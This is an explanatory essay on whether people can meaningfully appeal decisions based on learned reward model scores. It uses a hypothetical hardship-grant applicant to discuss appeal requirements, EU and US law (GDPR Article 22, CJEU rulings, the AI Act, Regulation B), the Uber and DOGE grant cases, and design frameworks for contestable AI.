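# Contesting AI decisions: can learned reward models support a real appeal?

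## Appeals and reward models

Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed if the challenge succeeds. Complaints offices, tribunals and courts have long given people some ability to contest decisions by officials, employers and banks. The term became more common as organisations began to hand such decisions partly or wholly to software. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes how the school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with a statistical system called EVAAS and ended some of their contracts based on the ratings. European data protection law now includes a right to contest some fully automated decisions, and several AI ethics codes include similar provisions.

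A right to contest a decision presupposes that the decision has a reason somebody can dispute. A reward model learns from human comparisons to give higher scores to what people preferred, but it returns only the score, so it is doubtful that a decision based on it has such a reason. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and researchers have used closely related models to rank claims on scarce goods. How far a person could appeal a decision based on a reward model's score depends on what an appeal requires and where that score is used.

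### The parts of an appeal

In a hypothetical case, Ms R. applies for a hardship grant. Her income is below the limit, but her file shows a six-month gap in employment, and the agency turns her down. The gap was parental leave, which the form did not record.

An appeal is a formal challenge to a past decision, made to someone with the power to overturn it. Ms R. first needs notice that the agency has decided and that she may object. She also needs a ground of appeal, the specific error of fact, reasoning or rule that she says the decision contains. Hers would be that the agency treated parental leave as ordinary time out of work. She then needs a reviewer who can reverse the refusal; a helpline that can only repeat the decision is not enough. The last element is redress, meaning whatever changes after a successful appeal, in her own case or in the system.

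Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, derived much the same sequence from a public consultation. In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on a proposed AI ethics framework, and 65 of the published submissions touched on contesting decisions or redress. Most of those wanted the procedures that already exist for human decisions, namely internal review by the body that decided, or external review by a tribunal, ombudsman or court. Many asked for concrete redress, such as a new decision or compensation. A number of them also wanted an explanation, which they thought would give people grounds for an appeal, but they said little about what it should contain. That vagueness is tolerable with a human official because the person can usually ask why, and in high-stakes matters officials often have to write down their reasons as they decide, as Lyons, Miller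 and Velloso (2020) point out in *Fair and Responsible AI*.

Real appeals fail at each of these points. Lyons, Velloso and Miller cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, on US states that used algorithms to make decisions about people. Some states didn't notify people of a decision, explained it inadequately, or didn't say how to appeal. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation. Many of the 230 who had appealed ran into problems, such as finding no instructions for starting an appeal or getting no answer after sending one. An institution could fix most of these problems with clearer letters and more staff. A missing ground is harder to fix, because a letter can't give a reason that the decision process never produced.

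### Contesting, recourse and justification

Suppose the agency tells Ms R. that she would have got the grant if she had worked for six more months. This is recourse, which means advice on what a person could change to get a better decision next time, and it assumes the first decision was correct. It does not help her appeal, because she argues that the decision was wrong when the agency made it.

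Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contesting by referring to the fact a decision maker is trying to determine, such as whether a borrower will repay. A borrower who follows recourse advice changes that fact by paying off other debts, which makes her a better risk and gets her the loan. A borrower who contests the decision maintains that she was a good risk all along and wants the decision to reflect that.

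Recourse and contesting also involve different relationships with the institution. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as cooperative, because the person accepts the decision and trusts the advice. Contesting is adversarial, and an institution may prefer that nobody finds an error, since an error can reduce trust in it or expose it to liability. Recourse advice has to concern things a person can change, while a ground of appeal often concerns things she can't, such as her race or, for Ms R., a past period of leave. So an institution can give people plenty of recourse advice and still leave them without grounds for appeal.

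Huang and Grote also separate contesting a decision from justifying the use of a system at all. To justify a system, developers and institutions have to show that it is reliable and fair over the whole population. A person who contests a decision has to argue that the system probably got her own case wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time may be well justified and still wrong about one person in twenty, so citing its overall accuracy does not answer her.

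How much Ms R. has to show depends on the stage her challenge has reached. What Huang and Grote call a triggering standard requires only enough evidence to start a review, which they take to mean evidence of a serious possibility of error. An overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote base their account of contestability on the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues require stronger evidence, which should lead decision makers to reverse a decision by their own principles. They reason that most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court. The choice of standard greatly affects how contestable any system looks. A letter from Ms R.'s employer confirming the leave would very likely meet the triggering standard. Whether it should also win her the grant depends on how much the gap counted against her.

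### One decision or all of them

An appeal can correct a single decision (local contestation) or also correct how the system decides later cases (global contestation). Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) draw this distinction in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* to criticise earlier systems, in which a user could correct one output but the underlying logic would repeat the mistake. Their own system, which recommends treatments for an aggressive brain tumour, keeps a shared set of arguments for each treatment, so a correction to one argument carries over to every later patient to whom that argument applies. In their case study, challenging how the system handled a single case substantially improved its performance.

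*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that contestation does not reliably progress from individual remedies to wider change, and that institutions often treat the two separately. An institution may repair or abandon a system and still leave the people the system harmed without a remedy. Ms R.'s agency could pay her but leave its form unchanged, and the next parent back from leave would meet the same refusal. Or it could add a box for parental leave to next year's form and let her refusal stand. An appeal system that counts only reversed decisions, or only repairs to the system, would miss one of these failures.

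### From a learned reward to a decision

To build a reward model, developers show people two things, often two answers from a chatbot, and ask which is better. They collect many of these choices and adjust a neural network until it tends to give the preferred item the higher score. The network can then score items that nobody has compared. An institution may use this score, called the learned reward, to rate or rank people directly, or a developer may use it to train another model, called the policy, which then makes decisions about people.

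Work on kidney exchanges comes close to direct scoring. In these exchanges, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm picks the swaps. Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked people to choose between two invented patient profiles at a time and fitted a score to each profile. A young patient who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy scored 1.00. The same patient with a history of cancer scored 0.24, or 0.13 under a second fitting method. The algorithm uses the scores only to choose among solutions that match the largest possible number of patients.

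*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) tested this on a simulated exchange, where high-scoring profiles got significantly more of the matches. A committee sets the priorities for the real US national exchange, in a way the paper calls opaque and ad hoc. If a hospital adopted the learned scores, a patient could object that it had filed her under the wrong profile. She would have a much harder time objecting to the 0.24 score itself, which pools the choices of every survey respondent without recording their reasons.

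Other projects of this kind score organisations or policies rather than individual people. With 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, researchers modelled how donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations would share out donated food. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2017) reports that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) describes models for 18 stakeholders, each of which ranks food pantries and similar organisations using eight features, such as travel time, local poverty rates and the number of weeks since the last donation. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), stakeholders compared whole rules for allocating hearts, rather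 than individual patients, by measures such as life-years gained per transplant. Most of the time they also explained their choices, which the data for reward models usually leave out.

Scores that rank people are common. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) lists LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, the allocation of housing services to homeless people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and the points that US kidney exchanges use. But a ranking score need not come from human comparisons, and a points table written by a committee is far easier to contest. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example closer to a reward model, mentioning online hiring platforms among the users of rankings built from pairwise comparisons. It warns that such comparisons can carry bias and discrimination. Live systems that rank individual people with an actual reward model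 appear to be rare, but it is hard to be sure because companies often treat how their systems work as a trade secret.

Reward models are ordinarily used to train a policy. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. After training, the policy can work without the reward model. If someone then asks the policy to judge an application, it produces text, and there may be no learned score for the applicant. In 2022, OpenAI described training the original ChatGPT this way. Later versions have also had other kinds of training, so it is hard to tell how much of a given answer results from a learned reward.

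Officials have already used ChatGPT to make funding decisions. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million, after staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One prompt, which Fortune (2026) quotes, began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. The staff gave no clear definition of DEI, according to ABC News' *2 DOGE staffers say 'no' regrets for people losing income* (2026). The works they labelled as DEI with ChatGPT's help included an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

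Grant holders and scholarly societies sued. In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the cancellations unconstitutional and permanently barred the government from terminating the grants (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). She found no "meaningful review" of whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense, according to the legal site SDNY Blog. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

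So the plaintiffs could win on what people had done with ChatGPT, without showing how it reached its answers. They could do this because the criterion was unlawful and DOGE had no authority to end the grants. A grant holder who complained only that ChatGPT had misapplied a lawful criterion to her project would have had just a "yes" and a line of text to contest.

Language models may also come to rank people in need. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had several models compare homeless households in St. Louis in pairs, using assessments from 2021 to 2024. It built a complete priority list from the answers and compared it with the rankings in actual use. This was a research test and did not affect any household's place in the queue.

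Ms R.'s case is the simpler one because her agency decides directly from a reward model's scores. The model was trained on caseworkers' choices between pairs of files. It scored her file 1.1, below the 1.5 needed for a grant. The employer's letter may get her a review, but the reviewer then has to decide whether her score would have reached 1.5 if the form had recorded her leave. The caseworkers' choices show which file each of them preferred, but not why. The missing record of her leave may account for all, part or none of the 0.4 shortfall. If the agency had instead used the reward model to train a language model and let that model decide, Ms R. would not have a score. She might have a paragraph of fluent reasons, but no assurance that any of them had affected the outcome.

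## What the law gives a person who contests an automated decision

Ms R.'s rights depend on where she lives and on what the agency did with her score. European Union law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and lets people contest the ones it permits. US credit law gives a rejected applicant no comparable right, but the lender must tell her its reasons. The US rule is harder to meet with only a score.

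European limits on automated decisions are older than most machine learning. As Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a French statute of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour. An EU directive of 1995 turned this into a general right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, keeps that right in Article 22.

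### The right to contest

Article 22(1) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Under Article 22(2), an institution may make such decisions only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An institution that relies on contract or consent must offer the safeguards in Article 22(3), which let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

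A public agency like Ms R.'s would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Article 22(3) does not cover that exception, so the authorising law has to supply its own safeguards. In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) held that these must include at least the same three rights. It also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition, which binds institutions even if the affected person never invokes it. If no law authorised the agency to make automated decisions and no other exception applied, Ms R.'s refusal would be unlawful even if the model had scored her accurately.

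If a law did authorise it, she could explain that the gap was parental leave, contest the refusal, and ask for a caseworker to look at her file. Article 22 does not define contesting, list grounds for it, or set requirements for the person who intervenes. Under the GDPR's general rules, an institution must respond to a request within a month, which it can extend by two more months if the request is complex.

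Article 22 does not apply when a person takes a real part in the decision. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that require that part to be meaningful, "not a token review", as Rijo notes. Article 22 still covers the decision if a caseworker approves every score, but probably not if the caseworker reads Ms R.'s file and treats the score as one consideration among several.

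Even then, she would keep her rights over her data. She can see what the agency holds about her and have it correct errors or complete the record. This helps because she can spot the missing leave without knowing anything about the model. But correcting a file does not reopen a decision, so the agency could record the leave and let the refusal stand.

### When a score is the decision

Many institutions buy scores from another company, and each can then claim that the other made the decision. In one case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the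 decisions. The data protection authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to court.

The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision. It considered the term "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Calculating a score counts as a decision if the institution that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The judges thought that a narrower reading would leave people unprotected. The credit agency would have no duty to explain the score, since it would not have made a decision, and the bank would be unable to explain it because banks generally don't have the information.

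A company that sold reward-model scores to a grant agency could therefore come under Article 22 if the agency nearly always followed them. The ruling is less clear about a score that an agency calculates itself for its own caseworkers. The lack of protection that worried the judges is smaller there, because the same institution calculates the score and makes the decision. Still, a caseworker who refuses nearly everyone scoring below 1.5 is hard to distinguish from a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low SCHUFA score.

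### What the person can find out

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU settled much of what that phrase covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The agency pleaded trade secrecy and lost in 2019, in a judgment that became final. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, nevertheless decided that the agency had done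 enough, so CK went back to court.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated under the same rule.

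The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and in a form she can understand. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the judgment, she has to be able to tell which of her data the company used and how. The company must explain even a complicated calculation. Giving her only a formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because a customer could not readily understand either. The judges suggested that the company could tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

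A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's law excluded access to trade secrets as a general rule, which national law cannot do. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

The CJEU also said that the main purpose of the information is to let the person give her view and contest the decision, which she cannot do properly without understanding "the reasons which led to that decision". The judges thus assumed that an automated decision has reasons. The word "actually" in their test suggests that a merely plausible explanation of the decision is not enough.

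### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person makes the final decision. It applies when an institution bases a decision on output from a "high-risk" AI system in any field listed in the Act's Annex III except critical infrastructure. Those fields include hiring, education and access to essential public benefits, so a system that scores hardship applications would very likely count.

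Article 86 lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not give her a right to have the decision reviewed or changed.

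On the wording of the Act, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. An amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and an article-by-article list of the changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, includes none to it.

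It is uncertain how useful the Article 86 right to an explanation will be before December 2027. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, which the Omnibus postponed. An institution could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which anyone can already read. The Omnibus also postponed section 3, which includes the duty to tell people that an institution is using a high-risk system on them. Ms R. might therefore have a right to an explanation but never learn that the institution had used such a system on her.

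A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission wants to move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Early in 2026 a compromise draft circulated among the member states' governments in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports with approval that the draft appeared to drop that change. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that three-way talks on the final law would follow. As of early December 2026 the proposal was still under negotiation and Article 22 was unchanged.

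### Uber's drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about it. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, and it concerned data transfers. The case began when a human rights association took complaints from 171 French drivers to CNIL, the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam.

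Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' reviews were too low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, while low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. No person took part in these decisions, and drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

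Gore-Langton reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) that Uber strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. The company said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Uber has appealed, and in October the EDPB noted that no court had yet made a final decision.

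Of these European cases, this one comes closest to a decision based on a learned reward. A customer's rating, like a caseworker's choice between two files, records what somebody preferred and not necessarily why. But Uber's customers had met the driver they rated, so he could at least object that a particular passenger had been unfair to him. Ms R. cannot make that objection, because the caseworkers whose choices trained the model were comparing other people's files.

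The Dutch authority could base its decision on the facts that software had acted alone and that Uber had not properly informed the drivers. It did not need to determine whether any driver deserved his ratings. The humanities grant holders in the United States won in a similar way. A challenge of this kind can stop an unlawful practice, but a driver does not learn from it whether his own rating was fair.

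### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, the new articles permit significant automated decisions if the institution provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The institution must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In the UK, Ms R. would have much the same rights on appeal as in the EU, but she usually could not argue that the agency should not have decided by machine at all.

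In 2026 Colorado's Department of Law was drafting rules to implement the state's new Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. An interim draft is dated 6 October, and later that month Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, filed a comment on how the rules should handle disclosure, correction and reconsideration. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill's summary of the comment, argues that an applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If she learns instead that the employer had four months of relevant experience on record for her and required twelve, she can question the record, the way the employer applied the criterion, or the inference it drew.

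Thornhill also asks for reviewers with the authority to change a decision, for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for records, made at the time, of what the human decision maker actually considered. The comment presents these safeguards as proposals, and the final rules may not include them.

Ms R.'s agency would have trouble meeting Thornhill's standard. It could tell her that it considered her employment history, but it could not give her a criterion like the twelve-month one, because the caseworkers only chose between files and never set one.

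Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or policies, or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

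The official commentary on Regulation B explains how a lender can find the reasons behind a credit score. The lender must name factors that the system actually scored, and it cannot leave out a principal factor, even one whose connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. One accepted method is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark, and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below their average. This suits a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. A lender that used a neural network to turn a whole file into one number would first need some way to divide that number among the factors.

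Regulation B also has weaknesses for the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" can be an adequate reason. This is close to the kind of notice Thornhill criticises. She also has no right to make the lender reconsider. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in the report, but the lender can stand by its refusal even after the credit bureau corrects them.

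### How much procedure the laws provide

Older laws on contesting decisions can set out the process in detail. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who finds an error on her bill has 60 days to write to the card issuer. The issuer must acknowledge her letter within 30 days. Within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, it must either correct the bill or investigate and explain in writing why it believes the bill is right. Until then it may not try to collect the disputed amount. The Act also lists what counts as an error, including a charge for goods that never arrived.

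US copyright law has a similarly detailed procedure for material posted online, which a platform can follow without deciding who is right. To be protected from liability, the platform takes the material down when a copyright holder sends a valid complaint. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright holder sues.

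Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can ask a search engine to remove results about them. The search engine must weigh their privacy against the public's interest in the information. It makes the initial decision itself, and the law prescribes little procedure for doing so.

Article 22(3) is closer to the right to be forgotten than to the billing rules. Apart from the general one-month deadline, institutions largely design the procedure themselves, including who reviews the decision, what evidence they consider, and whether a refusal takes effect during the review. The British safeguards are similar in form, and Article 86 provides for an explanation but no review. Under the GDPR, a dissatisfied person can complain to the data protection authority, and the CJEU has held that courts must fully review the authority's decision. This can take years. CK won her judgment in 2019 and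 was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in 2025.

The billing rules have another advantage. A cardholder knows firsthand that the goods never arrived, so she can state her ground without an explanation from the bank. Ms R. knows that she was on parental leave, but she does not know how the gap affected the model's output, and adding deadlines or forms would not give her that information.

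### Could a bare score satisfy these laws?

Suppose the agency writes to Ms R. that her file scored 1.1, that a grant requires 1.5, and that she may appeal. This might satisfy the wording of Article 22(3). She can explain her leave, contest the refusal and have a caseworker intervene, and none of these steps strictly requires the agency to have given a reason. The British safeguards would also require information about the decision, but the agency might claim that the two numbers provide it.

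Whether the appeal helps then depends on how the caseworker reviews the decision. A caseworker who makes a new decision from the corrected file doesn't need the model's reasons, but one who only checks whether the model made a mistake needs more than the model's score to tell.

The letter would fail the test in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling because it does not identify the data the agency used or explain how the agency used them. The agency could improve the letter without finding out why the model gave Ms R. that score. It could list the data in her file, explain that the model learned from caseworkers' choices, and report how her score changes when the gap is removed. The CJEU indicated that a national court could accept information about such changes as sufficient for a credit profile. If removing the gap raised her score to 1.5, Ms R. would have good evidence that the gap was the reason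 she did not get the grant.

But the agency's form has no place for parental leave. Removing the gap would only show how the model scores someone who never stopped working. The agency could therefore satisfy the court's test without showing how the model would score someone on leave, which is the question her appeal depends on.

Article 86 is harder to apply. The agency could argue that the system's role was to decide, and that the main elements of the decision were a score and a threshold. Ms R. could reply that an explanation has to be "meaningful" and that two numbers mean nothing to her. She would probably have the better argument, particularly if courts read "meaningful" as they do in the GDPR.

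If Ms R. had applied for a loan, a letter saying only that she had missed the qualifying score would be unlawful under Regulation B. The lender would have to name the factors that actually affected the decision, so it would need a reliable way to identify them from the model.

An institution might also publish rules for the system as a whole. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts that explaining every decision may be infeasible. He suggests stable public principles about what a system will and will not do, short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. A published principle that parental leave must not count against an applicant would give Ms R. a ground of appeal that did not come from the model, though she would still have to show that the model had counted her leave against her.

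## Contestable design and the reasons it assumes

Data protection law gives Ms R. a right to contest a refusal but leaves most of the procedure to the institution. Researchers in design and computer science have tried to work out what a contestable system would need. Their proposals usually include an explanation of the decision but differ on what it should contain, and several don't address whether the system has a reason for its decision that it could report.

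### Frameworks for contestable systems

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed academic work from 2016 to 2021 for properties that could help people contest decisions, and sorted them into five system features and six practices for developers. The features are safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinise the system. The practices include third-party oversight and open debate about data and modelling choices during development.

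Some of these features would work with a reward model. One safeguard is a second automated system, outside the institution, that checks each decision and sends the case to a person if it disagrees. Ms R.'s agency could add such a system without knowing why either model gave its score. But if both models read the same form, and it omits her leave, they could agree and both be wrong. Another feature lets people add context to the data behind a decision. Ms R. could attach a note about her leave, but a model trained on files without such notes would not have learned how much weight to give it.

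Explanations are harder to supply, because the agency has no record of why a person's file scored 1.1. Alfrink and colleagues draw on work by Sarra, who holds that contesting a decision requires engaging with its substance, not just voicing an opinion. To do that, the person needs to know how the institution reached the decision and why it considers the decision justified. She also needs someone who will answer her arguments about her own case.

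In the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied, some submitters asked for a right to contest a system's training data, features, decision rules or effects on whole groups, as well as its individual outputs. They recognised that individuals would struggle to do this and suggested class actions, audits and independent oversight. National Australia Bank argued that accountability should be the same whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. Only a couple of submissions discussed how someone might contest a decision within the system.

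*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) tries to make contestability measurable. It sets two formal conditions. First, every decision must come with an explanation that each affected person can act on, given her abilities and resources. Second, each person must have at least one input on which a challenge would succeed, by correcting the decision or changing the system. The overall measure is a weighted sum of these two conditions and the success rate of whoever succeeds least often.

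Neither condition requires the explanation to be true. Formally, an explanation is anything people can interpret that the system attaches to a decision. If the agency's letter blamed Ms R.'s refusal on a factor the model had ignored, it would still meet the first condition as long as she could act on it. The second condition is also weak, because it requires only one winnable case per person.

Moreira and colleagues also propose a score between 0 and 1, which an institution calculates from a questionnaire about eight properties of its system. A model that people can understand directly earns two points for explainability, and an opaque model with explanations computed afterwards earns one. The rating for explanation quality depends on how much users agree with ten statements about the explanations, so a clear but false explanation could score well.

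### Arguing from norms

Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate is an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision. A person contests the decision by citing a norm, a standard that decisions are supposed to meet, and the institution defends the decision the same way. Ms R. might cite a norm that parental leave does not count as unemployment. The agency might reply that applicants need a steady recent work history. They would be disputing whether the refusal was right, and neither side would need to know how the model produced it.

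To settle the dispute, someone has to decide which norm prevails. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea behind Algocate is sound but hard to put into practice, because it needs a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of arguments by strength. Ms R.'s agency has neither, and might not have needed a reward model if it had both.

A less demanding option, proposed by Aler Tubella et al. (2020), is to place a few rules around an opaque system and combine them with established software engineering methods so that people can contest it. For example, the agency could adopt a rule that parental leave must not lower a score, and test the model on pairs of files that differ only in whether they record leave. It would first have to change its form to include leave.

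### Three targets of a challenge

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, distinguish three things a person can challenge: the output, the reasoning behind it in her case, and the model as a whole. They leave aside errors in the input, because correcting those does not require any change to the model. Their example is a model that decides on loans by three rules:

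1. An applicant who is employed and has taken no career breaks has continuous employment.
2. An applicant with continuous employment gets the loan.
3. An applicant without continuous employment does not get the loan.

An applicant with a job and a history of career breaks does not meet the first rule. The model therefore treats her employment as not continuous and refuses her the loan under the third rule.

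She can challenge the output without knowing any of this, by saying that she should have got the loan. An explanation would still help, because if she learns that the breaks counted against her, she can produce evidence that her employer encouraged her to take them for training.

To challenge the reasoning, she has to say where it went wrong. Suppose her breaks were parental leave. If she can see the rules, she can object that the first one treats parents on leave as though they had stopped working. Leofante and colleagues consider this a stronger challenge than one based on an explanation that only lists career breaks as an important feature.

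The advantage looks small with three rules, since an applicant who hears "career breaks" could guess the rest. It is larger when a feature might count for more than one reason. A lender's model could mark an applicant down for career breaks because they suggest she may leave her job, or because people who take them tend to have less in savings. If she argues that parental leave is not a break in employment, she answers the first concern but not the second. To choose the right argument, she has to know which concern affected the decision.

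A challenge to the model as a whole need not involve any particular applicant. A bank manager or regulator who read the rules might notice that the definition of continuous employment does not allow for career breaks. The bank could then add an exception to the first rule for training and parental leave, and this change would also help later applicants.

Leofante and colleagues say that nobody can contest the reasoning or the model without an explanation. This seems right for the reasoning, but too strong for the model as a whole. As the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) notes in *The Right to Explanation*, US regulators look for discrimination by comparing hiring rates. They treat it as a warning sign if an employer hires one group at less than about 80% of the highest group's rate. They can calculate this without knowing how the employer decides. A similar comparison might show that parents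 returning from leave rarely get hardship grants, but it would not show the agency what to change in the model, or prove that leave was the reason for Ms R.'s refusal. The agency also could not make the comparison from its own forms, because they do not record leave.

Ms R. can therefore challenge the score itself, but she has no equivalent of the first rule to object to. Leofante and colleagues recommend computing decisions from explicit arguments, which would give her steps to dispute.

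### Must it be the real reason?

An agency that cannot explain how its model reached a score might still be able to defend the decision. Suppose it writes to Ms R. that the fund exists for people who fell into hardship while in work. This is a justification, a consideration that counts in favour of the refusal. It may not be the operative reason, which is the one that actually led to the refusal. The model may have given the gap a low score for some unrelated reason, or lowered her score because of something else in her file, and the justification could still be sound.

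In one of the most influential defences of a right to explanation, Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to decision makers, plan their lives around the rules, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This interest is strongest when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. In Vredenburgh's view, such an institution owes people an explanation that states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it.

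Even with evidence that something went wrong, people may need to know the reasons for a decision to recognize that they have grounds to contest it. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. That was enough evidence for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most applicants would not have known that a "red" score might be grounds for a complaint, because they would not know why the employer thought the test relevant to the job.

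Even so, Vredenburgh does not think people usually need the operative reason for their own decision. Her example is an Australian system that sent debt notices to people on welfare. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly treated people with seasonal or irregular work as having earned too much in periods when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their notices without a detailed account of their own case.

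The example works because the system actually calculated debts that way and the method was simple enough to state in a sentence. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who rely on them. For a neural network, she suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking whether it gives the same outputs on new cases. She also wants institutions to provide experts free of charge to help people understand and challenge decisions. *Humans in the contestability loop*, a design study with social counsellors, gives this some support. It found that explanations could help counsellors identify reasons to contest a decision.

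Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct, and that this understanding serves contestability better than access to an algorithm's inner workings. This plausibly describes what Ms R. wants. An accurate history of how the model produced the refusal would not entitle her to the grant if the refusal was correct, and if it was incorrect, she can show that by refuting the agency's justification.

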